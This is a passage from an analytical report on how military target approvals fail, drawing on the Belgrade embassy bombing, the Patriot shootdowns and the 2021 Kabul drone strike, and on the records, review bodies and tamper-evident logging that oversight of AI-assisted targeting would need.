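On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Staff had begun to prepare the target in mid-April, about three weeks earlier, so lack of time does not explain the error. They meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, some 300 metres from the embassy. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a House committee that July, in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

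The CIA had a street address for the procurement agency but needed coordinates. Staff checked three maps, but none marked the building, so an intelligence officer estimated its position with a land-navigation method that soldiers learn for locating distant objects. The method is too imprecise for aiming bombs. The officer chose the wrong building, and the target package did not include the method used to find it.

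Officials reviewed the nomination at three CIA meetings, and nobody asked about the method. Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff saw no warning in the package and assumed that the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates against a database, but a mapping analyst had entered the same information there, so the figures were bound to agree. Other staff searched for protected sites nearby, but every database they used listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.

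Tenet told the committee that nobody preparing an attack on a different building would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was. That is fair, but a reviewer could have uncovered the weak method without thinking of the embassy, by asking how the CIA knew that the building it had picked was the procurement agency. Tenet concluded that packages for targets in cities should state how confident the staff are in the location and what evidence they have for it.

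US officials had visited the new embassy, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address. One intelligence officer came across the nomination by chance and remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and found support for his doubt that evening, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned the target was on that night's list. He reached another officer in Naples, who told him the bomber was already on its way. The staff in Europe understood the intelligence officer to mean that the building was a legitimate target belonging to the same agency, even if it was not the headquarters.

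As with the general who approved the bunker strike in ten seconds, much depended on whether a doubt would reach senior people. In this case, the doubt never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the strike. Tenet named the organisations that reviewed the target but not the person who gave the final approval, and he conceded that recollections of the last call differed. He was also testifying about his own agency before it had finished deciding who was responsible.

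Speaking for the Pentagon, Hamre promised the same committee new targeting procedures (*Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999). Tenet said that government agencies would report every foreign embassy that moved or opened. Those reports would keep embassy locations up to date, but they would not have updated the entry for a building in Minab that had become a school.

### Approving what the system reports

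US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode a person has to authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado on 22 March had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, received no reply, and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, confirms that they followed their rules of engagement.

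Much had gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew was cut off from the wider air picture, and one of the two sets of identification codes had not been loaded. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It could not say for certain why the Tornado did not answer the query, but thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed.

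As a safeguard, commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could track a target but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. The F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Radar interference had produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to "ready". According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no enemy missile to hit, and the missile it fired locked on to the jet.

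A log of the incident would show a human order followed by a launch, which looks like an approval, but the officer had not decided to shoot at anything. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this was unjust and an example of hindsight bias. He had warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of running the system in automatic mode, and the Army had since reduced its crews' experience and training. He thought the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

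The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the system was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, and that operators were trained to trust it. In Iraq, though, almost everything in the sky was friendly. Over 30 days, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the soldiers could not question the sensors once the designers' assumptions no longer held. The board called for more operator control but admitted that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of each shootdown.

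### The white Corolla

A strike cell is a small team in an operations room that watches drone video, weighs intelligence and calls in strikes. On 29 August 2021 a Central Command strike cell in Qatar followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for eight hours and then approved a missile strike on it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

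Three days earlier a bomber had killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, and the cell believed that Ahmadi was preparing another attack there. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought the team's initial interest in the car was reasonable, because intelligence seemed to link it to suspect locations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said found that the team then showed confirmation bias, reading new evidence as support for what it already believed. Analysts saw Ahmadi hand over a computer bag, and the airport bomber had used a computer bag. When men loaded packages into the car that afternoon, the analysts took the packages for explosives, but the military later concluded that they were probably water canisters, the NZ Herald reported.

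The same belief shaped how people interpreted the strike's aftermath. A service member described massive explosions after the missile hit, and the military first took these as evidence of munitions in the car. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, officials later attributed the second blast to a propane or gas tank.

Said found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child at the compound, though he saw this on careful study and without the pressure of the moment. The drone crews and support staff could contribute context only through a secure chat. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) describes his proposed remedy, a "red team" member in the cell who would argue that the observed behaviour could be innocent.

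Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation, and concluded that they truly believed they were stopping an imminent attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accountability for Erroneous Kabul Strike Up to Combatant Commands* reports that he found no violation of law and no single person who had caused the error, which he called "an aggregate process breakdown". The full report is classified, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), so outsiders cannot check how he reached these findings.

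Central Command never completed a separate inquiry. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that the command released 66 redacted pages of it after a lawsuit. Outsiders can use those pages to check an early military statement that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. Six of nine witnesses said they learned almost immediately that civilians might have been killed, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

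### The war against Islamic State

The Kabul cell had predecessors in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war that began in 2014. In one case, American forces struck a car they believed held a bomb. The car was carrying a couple and their two children away from nearby fighting, and the strike killed all four and three other civilians. In another case, in Ramadi in November 2015, observers saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State position. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike. Neither case led to a finding of wrongdoing.

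The assessments are useful because they show what military staff concluded when they were writing internally. They show much less about how any one approval happened. A file can establish that observers mistook a child for an object without showing how long the approver looked at the video or whether anyone in the room objected.

A second Times investigation examined Talon Anvil, a special operations unit that called in strikes at the height of the war. It found that the unit "circumvented rules imposed to protect noncombatants" (quoted in Schifrin and Rogin, *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*). General Richard Clarke, who led US Special Operations Command, answered "categorically, no" when asked whether special operators were too quick to call in airstrikes, and pointed to the step-by-step process that commanders follow.

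A force can also avoid review by using an exception that the rules allow, most importantly self-defence. The Patriot batteries had no assigned role in shooting down aircraft in 2003, but they could defend themselves against missiles aimed at their radars, and a cut-off crew destroyed the Tornado under that permission. The Kabul strike was also officially defensive. Said contrasted such strikes with ordinary counterterrorism strikes, for which staff gather information over days. A self-defence rule is necessary because a crew with a missile a minute away has no time for review. But the cell in Qatar had eight hours, and somebody outside the team could have looked at the footage in that time.

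Larry Lewis, who had worked with the Pentagon on civilian casualties for more than a decade, told Schifrin that he had analysed thousands of strikes and seen the patterns of the Kabul strike "over and over again". He described a 2010 attack in Afghanistan in which US forces knew the direction of an enemy group but not its position. They searched in that direction with a drone, found three vehicles and followed them until an air attack killed dozens of civilians. US forces had treated the first vehicles they found in that direction as the enemy, as they later did with the first suspicious car in Kabul.

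### Which test would expose each failure

These cases contain five types of failure, often more than one at a time, and a reviewer who runs only one test will miss some of them. One test uses planted errors, which are nominations that the testers know are wrong and insert to see whether the approver notices. Another is blind re-review, in which independent experts decide a past nomination from what was available at the time, without knowing the original decision or the outcome.

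| Failure | Clearest example | Test most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bad data | Every database had the Chinese embassy at its old address | Trace each decisive fact to its origin and compare it with a source the force did not use |
| Confirmation bias | The Kabul cell read a bag and water canisters as parts of a bomb plot | Blind re-review of the same footage and reports |
| Checks that were not independent | Less agreed to fire on the basis of the *Vincennes* crew's own report | Planted errors that enter at the first step, with a count of how many later checks miss the same ones |
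| Exceptions used to avoid review | An eight-hour pursuit in Kabul ended in a strike under self-defence rules | Count the strikes made under each exception and compare the time used with the time available |
| Trust in automation | Patriot crews fired at what the software had labelled a missile | Planted errors in the software's output |

Blind re-review would probably have missed the error in the Belgrade case. Experts who received the original package would have seen a legitimate target, precise coordinates and no protected sites nearby. Most would have approved the strike, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the first decision. A reviewer has to trace the facts to their origins before asking experts to decide the case again, or they will rely on the same false information.

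The order of the evidence mattered in Kabul because the cell already suspected the car when it saw the computer bag. Experts who know the earlier intelligence when they watch the same video may repeat the mistake, so it would help to have some of them watch the footage before learning of that intelligence and write down what they think the man is doing.

Planted errors have a different weakness in that they test the approver and the equipment together. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that investigators focus on events too late in the process. It traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to the way the Pentagon buys software, with contractors settling the design years before operators can comment on it. Hawley told its author that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded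 the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

The official record on the *Vincennes* partly supports this argument. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude in real time, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes to them. Yet Fogarty also wrote that Aegis had performed excellently and as designed. A system can meet its specification and still fail to show the commander a number he needs, in this case the altitude. The argument does not excuse the adviser, whose own console gave the altitude. But if approvers miss most of the planted errors in a test, the reviewer should repeat it with a clearer display before concluding that they were careless.

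### How often approval fails

These investigations show how approval fails but not how often, because nearly all of them began with a disaster that was already known. Nobody could overlook the attacks on an airliner, an embassy and two allied aircraft. Ahmadi died in a capital city, where reporters could reconstruct his day. A strike that kills a family on a road in a war zone may leave no record.

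A reviewer would like to know the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that approvers refuse or send back, but can't infer it from investigations of wrong strikes alone. Suppose two forces each process 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Approvers in the first force catch 40 and let 10 through, a catch rate of 80 percent. Approvers in the second catch 10 and let 40 through, a catch rate of 20 percent. The first force fights near cities, where one wrong strike in ten comes to light, and the second fights in remote country, where one in forty does. Each force therefore ends up with one investigation, and the two reports could describe the same failures in almost the same words.

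The investigations also leave out strikes that went well. Said found confirmation bias in the Kabul cell, but he did not compare it with cells that had hit the right car. If analysts in those cells also ignored innocent explanations and happened to be right, the bias is a general habit that causes harm only when the first suspicion is wrong. If they had looked for innocent explanations, the Kabul cell was unusually careless. Each case would need a different remedy, and a reviewer who studies only failures cannot tell which is needed.

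Whether a strike is investigated can depend on luck. In March 2019, US airstrikes in Syria killed 80 people. Central Command says 16 of them were Islamic State fighters. That summer and autumn, two complaints to a Pentagon hotline raised possible violations of the law of war. The Pentagon's inspector general found, in a report that Bloomberg obtained, that Central Command did not pass the complaints up the chain of command, although at least one was credible when made. Bloomberg quotes a deputy inspector general as saying that the strike came to light because someone had called the hotline.

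The military replies that errors like these are rare and were made in good faith. Tenet told Congress that NATO had struck many hundreds of targets in 78 days "with very few errors". Crowe argued that a captain in combat cannot resolve every ambiguity before he fires. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* recounts that Said called the strike "very unique" and warned several times against drawing conclusions about drone strikes in general.

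Holding fire can also get people killed. The crew of the *Vincennes* knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark* the year before. In 1991, as *Machine Failing* recounts, a software timing error caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. A reviewer who tests only for wrong approvals will reward approvers who refuse everything, so a fair test must also include sound nominations.

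The evidence suggests that the military acted in good faith. None of these investigations found that anyone had knowingly attacked civilians or allies, and the *Vincennes* tapes and the Kabul interviews are both consistent with sincere error. Good faith is relevant to punishment, but it does not make an approval substantive, because an approver influenced by confirmation bias can be entirely sincere.

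How rare the errors were depends on the denominator. The two Patriot shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 coalition sorties, but Hawley counts them against the system's 11 engagements, which means that 18 percent of its decisions to fire hit a friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie suits a pilot who wants to know the risk of a flight, while the rate per engagement is closer to what a reviewer of approvals needs, though it leaves out the times a crew considered firing and held back. Similarly, NATO made few known errors among its hundreds of targets in the Belgrade campaign, but the CIA picked only one target in the whole campaign, and it was the embassy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). One case is too few for a rate, but it suggests that a large campaign can have a low overall error rate even when one of its processes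 for choosing targets is weak.

The Times files and Lewis's work cover many more cases, which reduces the concern about selection bias but does not remove it. Each Times file began with a report of civilian harm, so the files omit strikes that nobody reported, and Lewis gave no figure for how often the patterns he described appeared. His most useful observation is that the same special operations forces took great care in some periods and much less in others, including in Syria. He attributed the difference to whether senior leaders had insisted on care. If he is right, fighting quickly does not entail a fixed error rate, and a reviewer cannot assume that last year's rate still holds.

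## Who can review approvals and what records they need

A reviewer needs a military's records of what each approver saw and did to learn how well its current approvers catch wrong target nominations. Most of those records are classified and stored on systems that the military or its contractors run. Only some reviewers can demand them.

### What each reviewer can demand

| Reviewer | What it can compel | Main obstacle |
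|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Military records, interviews with staff, documents from contractors | The Secretary of Defense can halt an inquiry on national security grounds |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena or by withholding money | A majority has to want them |
| Court | Documents and sworn testimony, once a case goes ahead | US judges usually dismiss suits over strikes |
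| Standing commissioner on the British model | Documents, explanations and access to systems, without waiting for a complaint | No such office for strikes seems to exist |
| UN fact-finding mission | Nothing | Governments can refuse entry and records |
| Open-source investigators | Nothing, except through freedom-of-information suits | Approval records stay classified |

Of the possible reviewers, an inspector general starts with the best access. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), a letter that opened an inquiry in May, cites a law entitling the office to any personnel and materials it considers necessary. The office can also subpoena companies, which would help if Palantir holds a targeting system's logs. If the Secretary of Defense halts an inquiry, he has to give Congress his reasons.

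Officials sometimes refuse reviewers access. While reviewing the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm, the DoD Inspector General (2026) asked to observe a steering committee meeting and to open the software tool that tracked the programme's progress. Policy officials refused both requests. They said the tool's data would be no use because commands had entered their progress incorrectly. The Joint Staff said it had verified the commands' progress, but the evaluators could not check this without the tool.

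Even when an inspector general gets the records, the public may not see the findings. In February 2026 the DoD Inspector General issued a classified advisory on targeting terminology, with no redacted version. According to the May report on civilian harm, the Joint Staff had not standardised how much confidence in the intelligence an approver needs before treating a target as positively identified, which may be one of the problems behind the advisory. A reviewer comparing two commands needs each command's definition of positive identification, because the same words may stand for different amounts of evidence.

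Congress can subpoena the Pentagon, but enforcing a subpoena against the executive in court can take years. Withholding money works faster. The defence act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the armed services committees received unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats. Legislators without a majority write letters, as Sen. Warren's office did after a US strike in Syria in May 2023 killed a man who may not have been the al-Qaeda leader Central Command had described. The letter relied on the publicly reported timeline. Democrats may get more access to records in January 2027, when they take control of both chambers. They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

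The command's own investigators had access to far more information about the Syria case than the senators did. According to CENTCOM's *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), General Michael Kurilla ordered the inquiry a month after the strike, and the command issued its public statement in May 2024. Although a command investigating itself is not an external reviewer, its investigators will have collected much of what an external reviewer needs, so the reviewer should ask for their evidence as well as their conclusions.

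American courts rarely examine the evidence for a strike. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owner of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998, holding that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack. In 2017 it dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen on the same ground. Freedom-of-information suits have been more successful, and one of them produced the 66 pages on the Kabul strike. A Dutch court, the district court in The Hague, ruled in 2022 that the Netherlands had unlawfully bombed an Afghan compound in 2007. The state lost because, like Uber in Amsterdam, it held the records but could not adequately show from them why it had considered the compound a military target.

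The powers of Britain's judicial commissioners, who review surveillance but not strikes, would suit a reviewer of strike approvals. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for intrusive surveillance generally takes effect only after a commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, approves it. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and a commissioner decides within three working days whether to approve it. The commissioners' office also inspects agencies on its own initiative, and officials must give it the documents and system access it needs.

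The inspections would be easier to apply to strikes than the approvals. A commissioner could examine a planned attack on a building beforehand, but not an attack on a truck that will be gone in an hour, and a refusal three days later could not undo any deaths. The British commissioners also refuse very few warrants, which could mean that ministers send them sound applications or that the second signature adds little. Reviewers of strikes face the same difficulty in interpreting high approval rates.

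UN fact-finding missions rely on voluntary cooperation, which Israel, for instance, has refused to give the UN Human Rights Council's commission on the Palestinian territories. A tribunal created by the Security Council has more power. The one for the former Yugoslavia could order governments to hand over documents, and in 1997 its appeal judges suggested that a single judge might examine sensitive ones in private. But the United States could veto any such tribunal on its own strikes.

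Outside investigators can often establish what a weapon hit and who died, sometimes before the military does, but they rarely learn what the approver saw. *Killing Spree*, a study by the advocacy group WOLA of the US campaign against alleged drug boats, says the administration posts videos and general information about each attack and keeps nearly everything else secret. Outside investigators help most by telling a reviewer with stronger powers which files to request.

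### Checking the steps and checking the judgment

Good access helps little if the reviewer uses it to answer an easy question. The DoD Inspector General's 2021 evaluation of Central Command took two years and found that officials had followed the procedures before strikes. Evaluators interviewed staff and read documents at offices from Florida to Qatar and Afghanistan. They concentrated on three of the six phases of targeting. They also checked what the Inspector General calls "a historic sampling of strike data", but the published text doesn't give the number of strikes in the sample or explain how the evaluators chose them.

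The evaluators state in an appendix that they used no computer-processed data. Inspectors general routinely include a statement on this point because evaluators who rely on a computer system's output must explain how they tested its reliability. The statement suggests that their conclusion did not rest on system logs, such as records of when an approver opened a package or what changes staff made to it, though they may still have read electronic files.

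The evaluators were testing compliance, meaning whether staff followed the rules for validating the target, estimating the civilian harm, and getting a signature from a person with the right authority. Testing substance means checking whether different evidence would have led to a different decision.

Checking a random sample of strike files for the required steps can show whether approvers complied, but not whether they missed a wrong identification. Suppose a force carries out 2,000 strikes, and a reviewer picks 60 at random and finds every step in every file. This is good evidence of compliance, because if 5 percent of the strikes had lacked a step, the sample would have included at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But if 100 of the strikes rested on wrong identifications that the approvers missed, the sample would include about three of them, and their files would look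 as complete as the others. Doubling the sample would add about three more such files without revealing the errors.

Reviewers have to sample from all nominations, because a sample of strikes also leaves out the nominations that an approver refused. If one approver refused 500 weak nominations and another refused none, a reviewer who looked only at strikes would see only approvals from both.

Compliance is still worth testing first because the test takes little effort and its results are hard to dispute. If the rules required a lawyer's review and no lawyer saw the file, the reviewer can report a violation without assessing anyone's judgment. The 2021 evaluators did find fault with Central Command's post-strike records. It had handled civilian casualty allegations so inconsistently that it could not show whether its subordinate commands had followed policy. The task force for Iraq and Syria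 then reviewed its own files on allegations from December 2019 to March 2021, reported a single administrative error, and sent a signed memorandum. The inspector general closed the recommendation. Nobody outside the command seems to have asked whether the decisions in those files were right.

The evaluation covered only conventional forces, so it cannot be used to clear special operations units such as Talon Anvil. An earlier, classified report dealt with special operations. The evaluation also could not have provided warning of the Kabul strike, which happened three months after it was published. Comparing files with procedures does not show whether a strike cell would notice evidence that contradicts its suspicions.

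### Two inquiries in 2026

In May 2026 the inspector general began a similar inquiry into Southern Command, which runs the attacks on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Its stated objective is to determine whether officials followed the six-phase targeting cycle. The office started the inquiry on its own initiative. It would not give Military Times a timeline, saying it wanted to "preserve the integrity of our work", according to *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military's strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026). No results seem to be public. The Lead Inspector General's quarterly report, *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), puts the operation's cost up to the end of June at about $820.9 million, but the public knows far less about the evidence against any one boat.

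The Pentagon watchdog's evaluation will not examine whether the boat strikes were legal, according to *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (Finley, 2026). The attacks had killed at least 193 people by the time of that report. Two men survived the first attack, in September 2025, and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The White House said the second strike was carried out in self-defence to ensure the boat was destroyed, and that it complied with the law of armed conflict.

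That second strike could pass a test of the targeting cycle, since the cycle's last phase can end in a recommendation to strike again. A separate, substantive question is whether the person who approved the strike knew about the two men and considered that the law protects the shipwrecked. The inspector general could still ask this, because the opening letter allows the office to revise its objective as the work proceeds.

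The inspector general published the other inquiry, into civilian harm, on 13 May. In 2022 the Pentagon had adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, but by the end of September 2025 it had fully met none of the objectives. One action was to create a database of civilian harm reports from every command in a standard form. The Army stopped funding the database in 2025, during the same cutbacks in which the programme lost many of its staff.

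It is hard to judge how much reviewers lost. The inspector general's summary describes the database as on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but an appendix reports that users who tested it had found it unusable, with significant problems in how it managed data. The database was designed to record harm, not approvals, but a working version would have helped reviewers trace harm back to approvals. A reviewer could use standard reports to find strikes that killed civilians, pull the approval file for each, and compare those files with a random selection of others. Without such reports, someone has to compile the list of strikes from each command's separate records.

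Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, rejected the inspector general's recommendation to draw up a plan for meeting the department's legal duties on civilian harm. He argued that the department already complied, because it had appointed the senior official the law requires and its civilian protection centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to oversee uniform standards for recording harm, and left the recommendation unresolved.

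### A strike that may have involved AI

An approval file may not show whether software suggested the target. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped find targets and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end" (Bloomberg, *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes*, 2024). One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

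Two years later, reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

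Some later accounts turned this into a broader admission. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, wrote that the department had said it could not determine whether AI was used in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The spokesperson had addressed only whether one strike belonged to a group that a colleague had mentioned in an interview. Both replies can be true. Investigators may have found no mention of AI in the file, and the spokesperson may have had no list of the strikes Moore meant.

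Even on the narrower reading, a reviewer can learn little from a file that doesn't mention AI if nobody recorded its use or looked for it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says that none had explored the technology behind the choice of target. A reviewer who doesn't know that there was an AI recommendation can't test whether the approver relied on it too heavily. Practice may have improved since. By 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of Maven, had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. A reviewer should check whether the label stays attached when an analyst copies the product into a target package.

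### The records to secure

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Target package as it stood at approval | The evidence the approver could have used |
| Dates and origins of the data | Whether imagery or database entries were stale, and whether two sources were really one |
| Model and software version, with settings | Which test results and known faults apply |
| Recommendation as displayed, with any score or rank | What the software proposed, and whether the approver departed from it |
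| Screens and files opened | The most the approver can have examined on that system |
| Timestamps | The order of events and the longest possible review |
| Edits to the package | Who corrected a fact, and whether a doubt disappeared on the way up |
| Chat and voice recordings | Questions and warnings that never reached the package |
| Legal advice | What the lawyer had to go on, and any conditions the lawyer set |
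| Refusals and returns | Whether the approver said no, for what reason, and what happened next |

Staff keep adding to the package, so a reviewer who opens it a year later may see imagery and notes that arrived after the strike. The reviewer needs a locked copy made at the moment of approval and the package's edit history. In the Belgrade case, the package that reached the reviewers did not mention how the CIA had located the building. An edit history would show whether staff removed such a detail or never entered it.

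Reviewers need fuller records for language models than for most software. The same question can produce a different answer the second time, so rerunning the model will not reliably recover what the approver read. The force has to store the question, the documents the model drew on, and the answer. It also has to keep that version of the model available so the reviewer can test how it handles similar packages. Keeping the version available is already a concern for the Iran campaign, because the Pentagon has since moved to replace the model it used.

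Logs of opened files can help establish that an approver did not see the imagery, but not that the approver studied it. If the approver never opened the file and nobody showed them the imagery in a briefing or on paper, they gave approval without seeing it. If they did open it, they may have left it on the screen while doing something else. Reviewers also need to check that the systems' clocks agree. If a chat server's clock runs 40 seconds behind the targeting system's, a warning that arrived 30 seconds after the approval will appear to have arrived 10 seconds before it.

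Doubts are most likely to appear in chat messages, because chat was the only channel through which the drone crews in the Kabul strike could add context. Some of these messages may be outside military networks. In March 2025, Hegseth discussed strikes in Yemen on the commercial app Signal. The DoD Inspector General (2025) later pointed to a companion review that recommended better training for senior officials in using electronic devices, partly to meet record-keeping rules. A request for records should therefore cover personal phones and outside apps as well as military networks.

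The Pentagon may withhold a lawyer's advice as privileged, but the reviewer can still ask when the lawyer received the package, which version the lawyer saw, and whether the answer was yes, no or yes with conditions. If staff changed the casualty estimate after the lawyer signed off, the reviewer could tell from those three facts.

Reviewers should first request an order to preserve all records, before any argument over access. Drone video, chat and application logs take up storage space and systems may delete them on a schedule, while a signed approval form will probably still exist in five years. A reviewer who requests the forms first may find that the more revealing records have been deleted.

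### Making records tamper-evident

A force under investigation holds the evidence about itself, so a reviewer needs a way to check that nobody has altered it. One way is to use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The common standard SHA-256 produces a string usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of an imagery date in the file produces a completely different string. There is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file.

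In a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested using hashes to verify a treaty against autonomous weapons. Each state would keep secret records as evidence that a human had controlled an attack, and would lodge a hash to commit itself to their contents. If another state later questioned the attack, inspectors could ask for the original records and check them against the hash.

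The same method would work for approving a strike on a warehouse. When the approver decides, the software saves the package, the recommendation, the log of opened files and the decision as one record. It adds a long random number to the record, calculates the hash of the result and sends only the hash to a custodian outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, who notes when it arrives. A year later, a reviewer with the right clearance obtains the record and repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the date of the imagery from 2016 to 2025, the new hash will not match the custodian's.

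The random number stops outsiders from guessing a record's contents from its hash. If the software hashed only the word "approved" or "refused", anyone could hash both words and see which result matched. An adversary could test a list of map coordinates in the same way. With a long random number in the record, the adversary would have to guess that too, which is not feasible.

Sending a hash for every approval would also reveal how many there were and when. To avoid this, the force can combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remains. With 340 records in a day, that takes nine rounds. The custodian receives only the final hash, at midnight. To verify any one record later, the reviewer needs that record and at most nine other hashes, which reveal nothing about the other 339 records. However, someone could rewrite a record at noon, before the midnight deposit,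 and nobody would know. Hourly deposits would leave less time for such changes. A unit that has lost its communications, like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, would have to store its hashes and send them late, which would weaken the guarantee that its records are unaltered.

A matching hash proves that the record has not changed since the deposit, but not that the record was true. The Belgrade package would have passed this check even though it identified the wrong building. A hash also cannot show that the approver read anything, or even that the approver was the person at the keyboard, because the system records only whose login was used.

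Missing records are harder to detect than altered ones. A force could fail to deposit records that would embarrass it, so the reviewer needs a count from another source. If aircrews' reports list 340 targets struck and the force can produce deposited approvals for only 331, nine strikes need an explanation. Refused strikes don't appear in aircrews' reports, so the software should number every nomination when an analyst creates it. A deleted refusal will then leave a gap in the sequence. If the force destroys a record after depositing its hash, the reviewer will know that the record existed but not what it contained.

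### The proposed duty to keep records

American law already requires federal agencies to document their decisions, but it does not specify how much of a targeting system's activity the Pentagon must keep records of. The Senate committee's draft defence bill is more specific. Its record-keeping requirement covers "target selection data and logic" in autonomous weapons and related AI systems, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would also create a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

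As summarised, the duty covers the data and reasoning behind the selection of a target, so a log of the software's own activity might satisfy it. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would also require records of "human operator actions" in enough detail to allow a review of compliance after an engagement. It calls for anti-tamper mechanisms in the system's hardware and software but does not mention hashes or an outside custodian. Because a refused nomination never leads to an engagement, the Pentagon could argue that it need not keep records of refusals.

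It is uncertain whether either duty would apply to Maven, because Schiff's bill, like the Pentagon's current directive, covers weapon systems. The House Armed Services Committee's version would address this gap by having the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The bill that the House passed in July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That programme would collect known failures, but not wrong nominations that an approver accepted and nobody noticed.

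None of this was law in early December 2026, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By November, the hardest dispute was over total defence spending. Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

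The defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the Pentagon keeps the assessment results for each model version, a reviewer could look up the error rate of the model behind a recommendation and ask whether the approver knew it.

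## Measuring review time, workload and refusals

A reviewer can learn much about a force's approvals without opening the target packages. The duty roster shows how many approvers were working. The system's logs show how many targets were nominated, when an approver opened each file, when they made the decision, and what they decided. These records reveal little about intelligence sources or methods, so a force has weaker grounds for withholding them than for withholding the packages.

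### How much time the staffing allows

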